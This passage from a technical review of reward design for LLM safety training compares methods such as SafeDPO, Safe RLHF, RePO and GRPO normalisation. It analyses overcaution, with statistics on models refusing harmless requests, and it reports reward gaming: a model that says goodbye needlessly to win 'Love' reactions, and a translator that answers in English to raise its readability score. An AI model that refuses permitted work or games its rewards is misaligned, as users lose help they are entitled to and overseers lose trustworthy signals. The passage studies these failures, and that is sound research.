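The ideal policy under this method provably never gives an unsafe answer, as long as the starting model has some chance of giving a safe answer to every prompt. The margin provably doesn't change this ideal policy, but actual training only approximates it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way gave harmless answers about 97% of the time, according to a trained cost model, and a very large margin of 50 made it less helpful.

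Human evaluators compared a model trained with SafeDPO to its starting model and to one trained with Dai and colleagues' method, which rewards helpfulness while limiting average harm. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, almost the same as the other method's 0.932 and 0.497, but used no reward model, cost model or reinforcement learning. The starting model scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness.

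XSTest shows a larger difference between the methods:

| Training | Safe requests refused | Harmless answers to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, without pairs that have an unsafe winner | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Reward for help, limit on average harm | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Removing the pairs with unsafe winners helped only a little, because the training data then had no examples of an unsafe answer losing to a safe but less helpful one. Swapping the winner and loser in those pairs adds such examples. But SafeDPO refused about 31 of the 250 safe requests, compared with eight for the method that limits average harm. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the strictness of the rule, which allows no answer that might be unsafe. The policy can therefore become cautious about harmless questions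 that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill someone in a video game.

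## When does a separate safety judge teach a model to refuse too much?

A safety judge that ignores helpfulness should give nearly every refusal full marks, because a refusal rarely enables harm. The judge might mark any other answer unsafe, rightly or wrongly, so refusing is the low-risk choice for a model in training. Refusing also earns the highest reward when safety has a large weight, when the judge often flags acceptable answers, or when refusing lowers the helpfulness score only slightly. Developers can counter this by penalising needless refusals or rewarding safe partial help.

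### When refusing earns more

Suppose a refusal always gets a safety score of 1, while an answer gets 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Let $h_a$ be the helpfulness of the answer and $h_r$ the helpfulness of the refusal. Under a weighted sum, with weight $w_s$ on safety and $w_h$ on helpfulness, the average rewards are

$$\text{answer: } w_s\,p + w_h h_a \qquad\qquad \text{refusal: } w_s + w_h h_r$$

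Refusing earns more when

$$w_s(1-p) > w_h(h_a - h_r)$$

The left side is the safety reward that answering loses on average, and the right side is the helpfulness reward that refusing gives up. If $p$ is 0.9 and refusing costs 0.5 in helpfulness, refusing pays once safety weighs more than five times as much as helpfulness. The break-even point depends heavily on $p$:

| Chance that the judge marks the answer safe | Refusing pays when safety outweighs helpfulness by more than |
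|---|---|
| 99% | 50 to 1 |
| 95% | 10 to 1 |
| 90% | 5 to 1 |
| 80% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 |

The probability $p$ describes the judge's verdict, which may be wrong, so for a harmless answer $1-p$ is the judge's false-alarm rate. Halving that rate lets the developer double the weight on safety without making refusals score higher than harmless answers. False alarms favor refusing because they lower the average reward for harmless answers but not for refusals, which the judge almost never flags.

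For a bread recipe, $p$ is close to 1 and refusing doesn't increase the reward at any realistic weight. $p$ is lower for harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, so we should expect most needless refusals there.

The product rule has a different break-even point. If safety scores are all or nothing, answering earns $p\,h_a$ on average and refusing earns $h_r$, so refusing pays when

$$p < \frac{h_r}{h_a}$$

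Suppose a full answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and a bare refusal scores 0.1. Refusing then earns a higher expected reward only when $p$, the chance that the safety judge passes the full answer, is below 11%. If a courteous refusal with good suggestions scores 0.7, the threshold rises to 78%. Scoring polite refusals generously therefore encourages the model to give them. This is useful for dangerous requests, where the safety judge would nearly always flag a full answer, but harmful for requests the model should have answered.

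When safety scores are graded, the average score replaces $p$ in both formulas. A judge that gives a minor lapse 0.7 instead of zero makes answering less risky.

The model can also give a partial answer. In the example of the user locked out of their car, safety had to weigh more than three times as much as helpfulness before an explained refusal scored higher than safe partial help. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy already produces, so a policy that never tries partial help can only learn to choose between answering in full and refusing.

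### Rewarding safety alone

In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) at the Chinese company Alibaba tested the extreme case, in which helpfulness has no weight. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The judge was Qwen3Guard, a classifier that labels text safe, controversial or unsafe. A response scored 1 if the judge labelled both its reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 if it labelled either one controversial or unsafe. Under this scoring, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering whenever $p$ is below 1.

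The team compared this with a hybrid reward, which used a separate reward model to score helpfulness, $h$:

$$R = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if the reasoning or answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if the response is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A refusal can earn at most −5 and an unsafe response at most −10. If they earn exactly those amounts, refusing pays only when

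$$p < \frac{5}{h + 10}$$

That means a $p$ below 50% for an answer with a helpfulness score of 0, and below 33% for one with a score of 5.

The table shows results for the version of the model that answers without a reasoning stage. Two other models, the moderation model WildGuard and the much larger general-purpose Qwen3-235B, judged safety.

| Reward | Refusals | Safe, according to WildGuard | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B |
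|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 12.9% | 64.7% | 47.5% |
| Safety only | 96.6% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Hybrid | 5.3% | 98.1% | 86.5% |

The jump in the refusal rate to 96.6% comes mostly from refusals of harmful prompts. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 benign ones, and the team reports one refusal rate without separating the two. If that rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model trained only on safety refused about 2,135 of them, including at least 135 of the benign ones (64%). If it covers only the harmful prompts, it doesn't measure over-refusal.

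The refusals did not spread to ordinary tasks. The model's score on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, went from 19.1 to 19.5, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests, fell only from 9.5% to 8.5%. A model that refused everything would have scored zero on both. This fits the prediction that refusals concentrate where the judge is likely to object. However, all the training prompts were harmful, so training also did not push the model to change how it handled maths.

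The hybrid model's refusal rate is low for a test made up mostly of harmful prompts. If the rate covers the whole test, the model refused only about 117 prompts, so it responded to at least 1,883 harmful prompts in some other way. WildGuard rated nearly all of the hybrid model's responses safe, which suggests that the model learned to redirect the user or give general answers instead of refusing. However, Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% of the responses unsafe.

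The two judges disagreed even more before training, so the hybrid reward did not create their disagreement. They almost agreed about the model trained only on safety because a refusal leaves little to disagree about. If a developer wants fewer refusals, judges will disagree about more of the model's responses, and the choice of judge will matter more.

The penalty of −5 is also imprecise. Every training prompt was harmful, so it only penalised refusals of harmful requests, and many of those refusals would have been reasonable. It also relies on Qwen3Guard to recognise refusals. On one test set, only 83.3% of the responses that the version used in training labelled as refusals were actually refusals. The penalty would have been wrongly applied to the other 16.7%.

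### Giving the model a reason to answer

A refusal rate measures over-refusal only if the model should answer every request in the test, like the safe ones in XSTest. OKTest and FalseReject also use such requests, and MOSSBench uses ones that come with images. Judges can fail these tests too, as Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness specialists did by nearly always preferring the refusal.

*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* includes a test of an explicit penalty. The model handles both text and images, and its reward gives safety a weight of 1.0 and helpfulness 0.2, the same five-to-one ratio as in the example above. Refusing a harmless request costs a further 0.3. If refusing also loses 0.5 in helpfulness, it pays only when

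$$1 - p > 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

The judge would have to flag more than 40% of answers to a harmless request before refusing paid. Without the penalty, 10% would be enough. The researchers removed parts of the reward and measured how often the model refused the harmless requests in MOSSBench:

| Reward | Refusing pays when $p$ is below | MOSSBench requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 60% | 19.7% |
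| Without the helpfulness term | 70% | 21.2% |
| Without the over-refusal penalty | 90% | 33.5% |

The refusal rates follow the predicted order, and the penalty mattered much more than the helpfulness term. Three results are too few to confirm the formula, especially since the loss of 0.5 is an assumption. The original model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had refused 24.6% of the MOSSBench requests, so the full method reduced over-refusal. The penalty did not make the model less safe. On a separate set of dialogues, users with harmful intentions got unsafe responses 15.8% of the time with the penalty and 18.0% without it.

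Instead of answering or refusing, the model could also ask the user a question when it was unsure, such as whether they meant to use two cleaning products together. Without that option, it refused 35.2% of the MOSSBench requests. Adding the option made about as much difference as the penalty.

A penalty like this requires the developer to know which training prompts are harmless, so the researchers added harmless prompts to the training data. A helpfulness score that the judge applies only to harmful prompts can't replace this penalty, as an experiment in *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates.

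Their reward for harmful prompts has four parts: whether the model's reasoning assesses the risk, whether the response avoids harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer is useful, which here means a clear refusal with constructive advice. The researchers also trained the model on maths, coding and general knowledge, where it had to give correct answers. They then tested a version that added benign prompts that look risky and rewarded the model for answering them. The first three columns of results show the share of harmless requests refused, and the last shows the average safety score on two sets of harmful requests.

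| 7-billion-parameter model | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 3% | 3% | 8% | 51.7 |
| SAVeR², without risky-looking benign prompts | 42% | 36% | 65% | 99.0 |
| SAVeR², with them | 10% | 18% | 39% | 96.1 |
| SafeChain, an earlier method | 0% | 0% | 6% | 59.3 |

Without the extra prompts, the model refused nearly half of the harmless requests on average, even though it was also rewarded for usefulness and its training data included plenty of ordinary problems. The usefulness reward only taught it to write better refusals. Maths problems don't resemble dangerous requests, so answering them gave the model no practice at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones.

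Adding the extra prompts and their reward halved over-refusal but lowered safety by about three points. The model still refused harmless requests almost five times as often as before safety training. It did worst on FalseReject, even though its benign training prompts came from that dataset. Because the experiment added the prompts and their reward together, either could account for the improvement.

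An over-refusal rate means little without a safety score. The model in the SafeChain row hardly ever refused a harmless request, but it scored only 59.3 for safety.

### Rewarding safe partial help

OpenAI's safe-completion training is meant to reward a safe, useful response to a risky request more than either a refusal or a full answer. Yuan and colleagues describe two graders. The first checks the final response against a written policy, giving 1 for full compliance, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and a score in between for borderline or minor violations. The second scores helpfulness, giving credit for doing what the user asked (direct helpfulness) and for a well-explained refusal with relevant alternatives (indirect helpfulness). The reward is the product of the two scores.

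Giving credit for indirect helpfulness risks teaching the model to refuse too much, as derived above. If a polite refusal earned 0.8 for helpfulness and a full answer 0.9, refusing would earn a higher reward whenever the answer's average safety score fell below 0.89. The design works well only if the helpfulness grader gives less credit for offering alternatives when the model could safely have answered.

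Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, high-level guidance that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that points to alternatives. The model could therefore already give partial help when the reward began to favour it.

The researchers trained two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. One learned through safe-completion and the other through an older method that rewards correct decisions to comply or refuse. A reasoning model graded their responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe as the other model on benign and malicious ones. On a scale from 1 to 4, its helpfulness was slightly higher on benign and dual-use prompts and more than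 a point higher on malicious ones.

The small gain on benign prompts is the most relevant to over-refusal. The large gain on malicious prompts mostly reflects better refusals. The scale gives 1 to a hard refusal, 2 to a response that offers safety education, and 3 to one with concrete, appropriate alternatives. A model can therefore gain two points without doing more of what the user asked. The researchers also averaged helpfulness only over safe responses, so the two averages may cover somewhat different prompts.

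A further test used 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of which only sounded dangerous. The two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

Human reviewers then compared the two models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five people judged each pair without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| | Refusal training | Safe-completion |
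|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than the other | 30% | 53% |

The remaining 17% of helpfulness comparisons were ties. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe. Reviewers again favoured the safe-completion model when they judged helpfulness and safety jointly, choosing the response with the better balance of the two.

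This is good evidence that the new method works better than the old one, but it doesn't compare separate judging with joint judging. The fine-tuning examples changed along with the reward, and OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illicit behaviour. What was allowed had depended on what the user seemed to be asking for, but now depended on whether the response would materially help someone cause harm. A single judge asked to pick the most helpful response within the new policy might have produced similar gains.

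A model trained with safe-completion can still withhold too much. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the question about igniting pyrogen in full, but refused outright when the same question was worded more suspiciously. GPT-5 declined to give currents or battery types. It suggested manufacturers' datasheets and certified firing systems, and offered a circuit template without numbers. A licensed fireworks technician would not get the figures they asked for, and a test that counted only outright refusals would not detect this.

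### What a refusal is worth

Developers who score safety and helpfulness separately still disagree about how to score a refusal. In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score responses to questions about images, using a scale from −2 to 2 for each quality. Their instructions state several times that a bare refusal must not get a positive harmlessness score.

| Scoring scheme | Bare refusal | Refusal with explanation and alternatives |
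|---|---|---|
| *Pragma-VL*, harmlessness (−2 to 2) | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| *Pragma-VL*, helpfulness (−2 to 2) | −1 | depends on the content |
| *SAVeR²*, harmful prompts (0 to 1) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| *SAVeR²*, risky-looking benign prompts (0 to 1) | 0.2 | up to 0.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues' test, helpfulness (1 to 4) | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, hybrid reward | −5 at most | −5 at most, if labelled a refusal |

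Most of these schemes discourage bare refusals by scoring explained ones higher. This improves the quality of refusals, but it can also reward them too much. *Pragma-VL* gives positive harmlessness scores only to refusals, while a completely harmless answer to a harmless question gets 0. The scheme doesn't specify a score for a safe, useful answer to a sensitive question, but 0 is the natural reading. An explained refusal would then score higher on harmlessness than a safe answer, so training could favor refusing even if the judge never mistook a safe answer for a harmful one.

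GPT-4o also chose one of five pairs of weights based on the question and the set of responses. Suppose a safe, useful answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, while a refusal with an explanation scores 0 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness.

| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness | Safe, useful answer | Explained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
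| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The instructions reserve the last two rows for questions that clearly involve risk. If GPT-4o mistakes a harmless question for a risky one, the refusal scores much higher than an answer. Wen and colleagues later adjust the weights according to how much GPT-4o's scores vary across five rounds of labelling, but that wouldn't correct a mistake GPT-4o makes consistently.

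The scheme that Sun and colleagues use for benign prompts that look risky has a related problem. A response earns 0.2 points each for recognising the user's good intentions, separating the safe parts of the request from the risky ones, offering a safe and practical solution, explaining the risks, and containing nothing harmful. A refusal that acknowledges the user's intentions, explains the risks and suggests an alternative could earn 0.8. A direct and correct answer to a question with no risky part might earn only 0.4, because there would be no risk to separate or explain. A second reward, for agreement between the model's reasoning and its answer, partly offsets this by favouring an answer when the model has reasoned that the request is safe. Still, the scheme may teach the model to add unnecessary warnings, and it could be one reason why over-refusal stayed well above its original level.

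A developer could easily find these problems before training. They could write a full answer, a partial answer, an explained refusal and a bare refusal to each of a few dozen harmless requests, score them all, and check whether a refusal ever scores highest.

### Joint judges can favour refusals too

Joint judges sometimes prefer refusals too, although they could avoid the problem by recognising that a safe but useless response is a bad one. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out tasks with software tools, such as reading files or posting messages. They had GPT-4o compare each pair of attempts at a task and pick the better one overall. They instructed it that the model should not refuse benign tasks, and that helping was better than refusing in borderline cases.

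In one training example, a user asked for a summary of recent research on the frequencies used in sound-wave therapy. The model made four attempts, and each attempt earned 1 point for every comparison it won and 0.5 for every tie.

| Attempt | Points |
|---|---|
| Found a research file and summarised it | 2.5 |
| Refused | 2.0 |
| Gave a general answer without using the tools | 1.0 |
| Listed common frequency ranges without using the tools | 0.5 |

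The request was harmless, but the refusal scored higher than both answers that didn't use the file. It also scored above the average of 1.5 points, so under GRPO this part of the reward would have made refusing more likely.

Agarwal and colleagues include the example to show that the judge was still somewhat too cautious. It is only one case, and the losing answers discussed health benefits without checking any sources, so the judge may have marked them down for their quality. Researchers could test whether model judges overvalue refusals in general by having people and models compare the same refusals and answers, and analysing harmless and dangerous requests separately.

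The effect on the trained models was mixed. AgentHarm, one of the tests, pairs each harmful task with a similar benign one. The table shows how often each model refused the benign version.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 23% |
| Phi-4 | 43% | 19% |
| Qwen3-30B | 34% | 39% |

Three of the four models refused more benign tasks after training with the joint judge, while Phi-4, which had been the most cautious, refused far fewer. Most of these differences could be due to chance. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B six more times with identical settings, the benign refusal rate ranged from 8% to 31%. Runs with higher refusal rates on harmful tasks also tended to refuse more benign ones. Because results vary this much between runs, a comparison of joint and separate judges would need several runs for each to avoid mistaking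 chance for an effect of the judge.

Prompts and tools can also cause over-refusal, independently of training rewards. The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 without training them. As ordinary tool-using agents, neither refused any benign tasks. When the researchers added a refusal tool and a prompt encouraging the models to think about safety, GPT-4o refused 19% of the benign tasks and GPT-5 refused 24%. The same change raised their refusals of harmful tasks from zero to more than 90%.

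## Should the balance be fixed in the data or adjusted during training?

A developer who merges the two scores into one label fixes the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness before training starts. Changing it later means recalculating the labels and training again. If the scores stay separate, the developer can set the balance during training or afterwards. The best-known method for setting it during training is Safe RLHF, in which Dai and colleagues chose a limit on harm and training adjusted the weight on harmlessness to meet it.

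### A cost model with a zero point

Alongside its helpfulness reward model, $R$, Safe RLHF has a cost model, $C$, that learns from harmlessness rankings and safety labels to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. If A is the more harmful answer in a pair, the cost model's penalty is

$$-\log\sigma(C_A - C_B) - \log\sigma(s_A C_A) - \log\sigma(s_B C_B)$$

Here $C$ is an answer's cost, $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability. The first term is the ordinary ranking penalty. The other two grow when an unsafe answer's cost falls below zero or a safe answer's cost rises above it.

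Suppose the cost model gives a score of 2 to the detailed answer about becoming a serial killer and 1 to the refusal. The ranking is correct, but the refusal is safe, so its score should be below zero. The loss is 0.31 for the ranking, 0.13 for the sign of the detailed answer's score and 1.31 for the sign of the refusal's score, a total of 1.75. Lowering both scores by 1.5 leaves the ranking term unchanged and reduces the total to 1.26. The same shift would not reduce a plain Bradley-Terry loss, which has only the ranking term.

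The two kinds of label can also conflict. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that when both answers are safe, the ranking term still raises the cost of the slightly more harmful one, possibly above zero. It therefore proposes a cost model trained on absolute safety labels. But when Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less, so the rankings seem worth keeping. Their own cost model put 95.6% of test answers on the correct side of zero in the first round of training, and about 85% in the two later rounds.

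### A limit instead of a weight

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \leq \text{limit}$$

The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. To enforce it, they trained the policy to increase $R - \lambda C$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the current weight on harm. They also divided the training signal by $1 + \lambda$, so that a large multiplier wouldn't make the updates larger. As training went on, they kept a moving average of the cost and updated the multiplier with

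$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha \lambda\,(\text{average cost} - \text{limit})$$

The multiplier rises when the average cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. The constant $\alpha$ controls how fast it changes. $\alpha$ was 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 later, but 0.1 makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

Suppose the limit is 0 and the multiplier starts at 1. If the average cost is 2, the logarithm of the multiplier rises from 0 to 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2, and the multiplier becomes 1.22. If the policy then becomes safer and the average cost falls to −1, the logarithm changes by 0.1 × 1.22 × (−1) = −0.12, and the multiplier drops to 1.08.

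These changes can alter which answer training favours. Suppose a full answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 1, while a cautious answer has a reward of 1.8 and a cost of −1.

| | Multiplier | Full answer, $R - \lambda C$ | Cautious answer, $R - \lambda C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.80 |
| After an average cost of 2 | 1.22 | 2.78 | 3.02 |
| After an average cost of −1 | 1.08 | 2.92 | 2.88 |

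The full answer scores higher at first. The cautious answer scores higher while the model is over the limit, and the full answer scores slightly higher again once the model is under the limit.

The logarithm keeps the multiplier above zero, but the update also slows down when the multiplier is small. When the multiplier is 0.1, an average cost of 2 would raise it by only 2%, compared with 22% when it is 1. A model that had been safe for a long time could therefore become harmful again faster than the multiplier recovered.

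### Comparison with seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with training on $R - \nu C$ with a fixed weight $\nu$. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and the three highest did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the improvements were still smaller than with Safe RLHF.

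The result is a little surprising because, in theory, a fixed weight should be enough. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that the best policy under a limit on average cost is also the best policy for one particular constant multiplier. The right weight may have been between two of the seven that Dai and colleagues tried, or a changing multiplier may help because real training stops well short of the ideal policy. Either way, the method has the practical advantage of looking for the weight within a single training run.

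Using GPT-4 as the grader is another reason for caution. When Chittepu and colleagues had the smaller GPT-4o-mini rate answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for scores from two separately trained models. A grader that doesn't separate the two qualities will tend to miss the trade-off this comparison was meant to measure. GPT-4 may have done better, especially as it compared pairs of answers instead of rating them one at a time.

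Human evaluations support the main result without relying on GPT-4. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers as harmful before Safe RLHF and 2.45% after three rounds of it. In human comparisons, the model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the final model would beat the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

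But we can't tell how much of the fall in harmful answers is due to the multiplier, because the researchers didn't also run three rounds with a fixed weight. In each round, they collected new preference pairs and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round, they also attacked the model themselves and added the successful prompts to the training set. Alpaca-7B was also a small model from 2023 that gave harmful answers more than half the time, and a current model that already refuses most dangerous requests has much less room to improve.

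### What a limit on the average allows

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give harmful answers. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". If one answer has a cost of −10 and another 5, the average is −2.5. The model meets a limit of 0 and the multiplier falls, although the second answer is clearly unsafe.

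Their alternative, RePO, counts the cost of a safe answer as zero, so safe answers can't offset unsafe ones. The average in the example becomes 2.5, and the penalty rises. RePO then trains the model only for helpfulness on safe answers, and for both helpfulness and harmlessness on unsafe ones. The weight on harm can never fall, so the researchers cap it.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with a publicly released model trained with Safe RLHF. Both models started from Alpaca-7B.

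| Model | Average cost | Safe, according to the cost model | Safe, according to GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |

The Safe RLHF model's average cost is far below any limit that Dai and colleagues used, yet nearly one answer in ten still has a positive cost. The two columns of safety rates are not directly comparable, because GPT-4 judged answers to mostly different prompts. RePO does better in both columns. The cost model might favour RePO because Peng and colleagues also used that model in training, but the difference is even larger in GPT-4's judgments.

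A limit that holds on average during training may also fail on new prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the finished model is to meet its limit.

### When one score varies more than the other

The multiplier can adjust for a difference in scale. If every harm score doubled, half the multiplier would be enough to meet a limit of zero. A fixed weight doesn't adjust, so its effect depends on how widely each judge's scores vary.

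GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Stretching one judge's scores therefore gives that judge more influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived how much. If two rewards are uncorrelated and have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the correlation between the first reward and the final training signal is

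$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}$$

With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 for the first reward and 0.98 for the second. The first reward has almost no effect on training, even though the developer gave both the same weight.

Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another, which varied more, for readability. In one example, a Llama model trained on the plain sum of the two rewards answered in simple English instead of Japanese, which scored 0.99 for readability. Across the test set, the model's readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

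To solve this, they normalise each judge's rewards separately before adding them together, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The Llama model trained this way improved slightly on both measures, and its win rate rose to 68.8%.

Suppose, for example, that the helpfulness judge scores the four answers to the user locked out of their car from 0 to 10, and the safety judge scores them from 0 to 1. The helpfulness scores have an average of 4.75 and a standard deviation of 3.5, so the full instructions, which scored 9, get a standardized score of (9 − 4.75)/3.5 = 1.21.

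| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Plain sum | Normalised helpfulness | Normalised safety | Normalised sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full instructions | 9 | 0.4 | 9.4 | 1.21 | −1.48 | −0.27 |
| B: safe partial help | 6 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| C: bare refusal | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.07 | 0.61 | −0.46 |
| D: refusal with an explanation | 3 | 1.0 | 4.0 | −0.50 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

As before, the plain sum puts A first when helpfulness has the wider scale. After normalisation, B comes first and training makes A less likely, whether helpfulness runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

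*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason to normalise the rewards separately. Suppose each of two rewards is 0 or 1, and GRPO compares two answers. If one answer meets neither goal and the other meets one, their training signals are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other answer meets both goals, the signals are the same, because GRPO divides by the spread of the total rewards, which has grown in proportion. With separate normalisation, the better answer gets 0.71 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. GDPO also rescales the totals across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

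Tests of the method covered tool use, maths and programming, but not safety. One experiment rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for answering maths problems correctly and for staying under a length limit. On the AIME problems, the model trained with GRPO got 23.1% right and went over the limit on 10.8% of its answers. With separate normalisation, the figures were 29.4% and 6.5%.

Normalising each reward separately doesn't settle a direct conflict between helpfulness and safety. Suppose two answers are helpful but unsafe, and a third is safe but unhelpful. If each quality is scored 0 or 1, all three answers total 1, so GRPO provides no training signal. Liu and colleagues present a group like this as an example of their method preserving the differences between answers. It does so for each reward, but with equal weights the two sets of normalised scores cancel exactly when added, so the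 developer still has to choose which quality counts more.

It can also magnify differences that don't matter. Suppose a user asks for a bread recipe, and the model gives three good answers and one refusal. The safety judge scores the refusal 1.00 and each recipe 0.98.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Plain sum | Normalised sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe 1 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.88 | 0.27 |
| Recipe 2 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 1.78 | −0.01 |
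| Recipe 3 | 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.68 | −0.29 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.04 |

The safety scores hardly vary, so dividing by their standard deviation of 0.01 turns a trivial gap of 0.02 into a gap of 2. The refusal then outscores two of the three recipes, and training makes it slightly more likely. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) instead uses a fixed mean and standard deviation for each reward, mainly because statistics that change with the policy can make early training unstable. A fixed standard deviation of 0.25 for safety would also help here, by reducing the gap to 0.08.

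Even after normalisation, changing a weight may not have the intended effect. In the maths experiments, Liu and colleagues found that staying under the length limit was much easier than solving the problems. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often a 7-billion-parameter model went over the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The same could happen with safety, because refusing is an easy way to earn a high safety score. A developer who halves the weight on safety to reduce refusals might see almost no change.

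When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Similarly, giving the safety reward only to helpful answers could work for harmless requests, but it would be a mistake for dangerous ones.

### Adding a third reward

Separate scores also make it easier to add another goal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, researchers at Meta added a third reward model to the two they already had for helpfulness and safety. The new model predicts whether a user will respond to a message with a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji. They trained it on a million examples from Meta's chatbot, where about one message in a thousand gets this reaction.

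The new reward conflicted with safety, because users rarely love a refusal, even when refusing is right. The researchers tried to filter such examples out of the training data, but this barely helped. They therefore left the bias in and relied on the safety reward to counteract it, which would have been impossible with a single merged score.

Researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Each reward applied to its own set of prompts. They then tested the models on real users, with at least a million prompts for each model.

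| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The safety score also fell, by a similar amount in both new versions. The researchers kept the weights on helpfulness and safety constant, but those weights became a smaller share of the total. Safety's share was 30% in the first version, 27% in the second and 23% in the third. Someone adding a reward would need to raise the existing weights to keep their shares the same.

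The 28% increase is about 28 more Love reactions per 100,000 messages. Some of it came from the third model saying goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes in every reply, which it learned to do because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The researchers suggest a future version could reward Love only when the helpfulness score is high enough. That would replace part of the weighted sum with a constraint, as Safe RLHF does for harm.

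### Changing the balance after training

All of these methods leave the balance fixed once training ends. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* describes a way to change it afterwards by adding and subtracting the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) of trained models.

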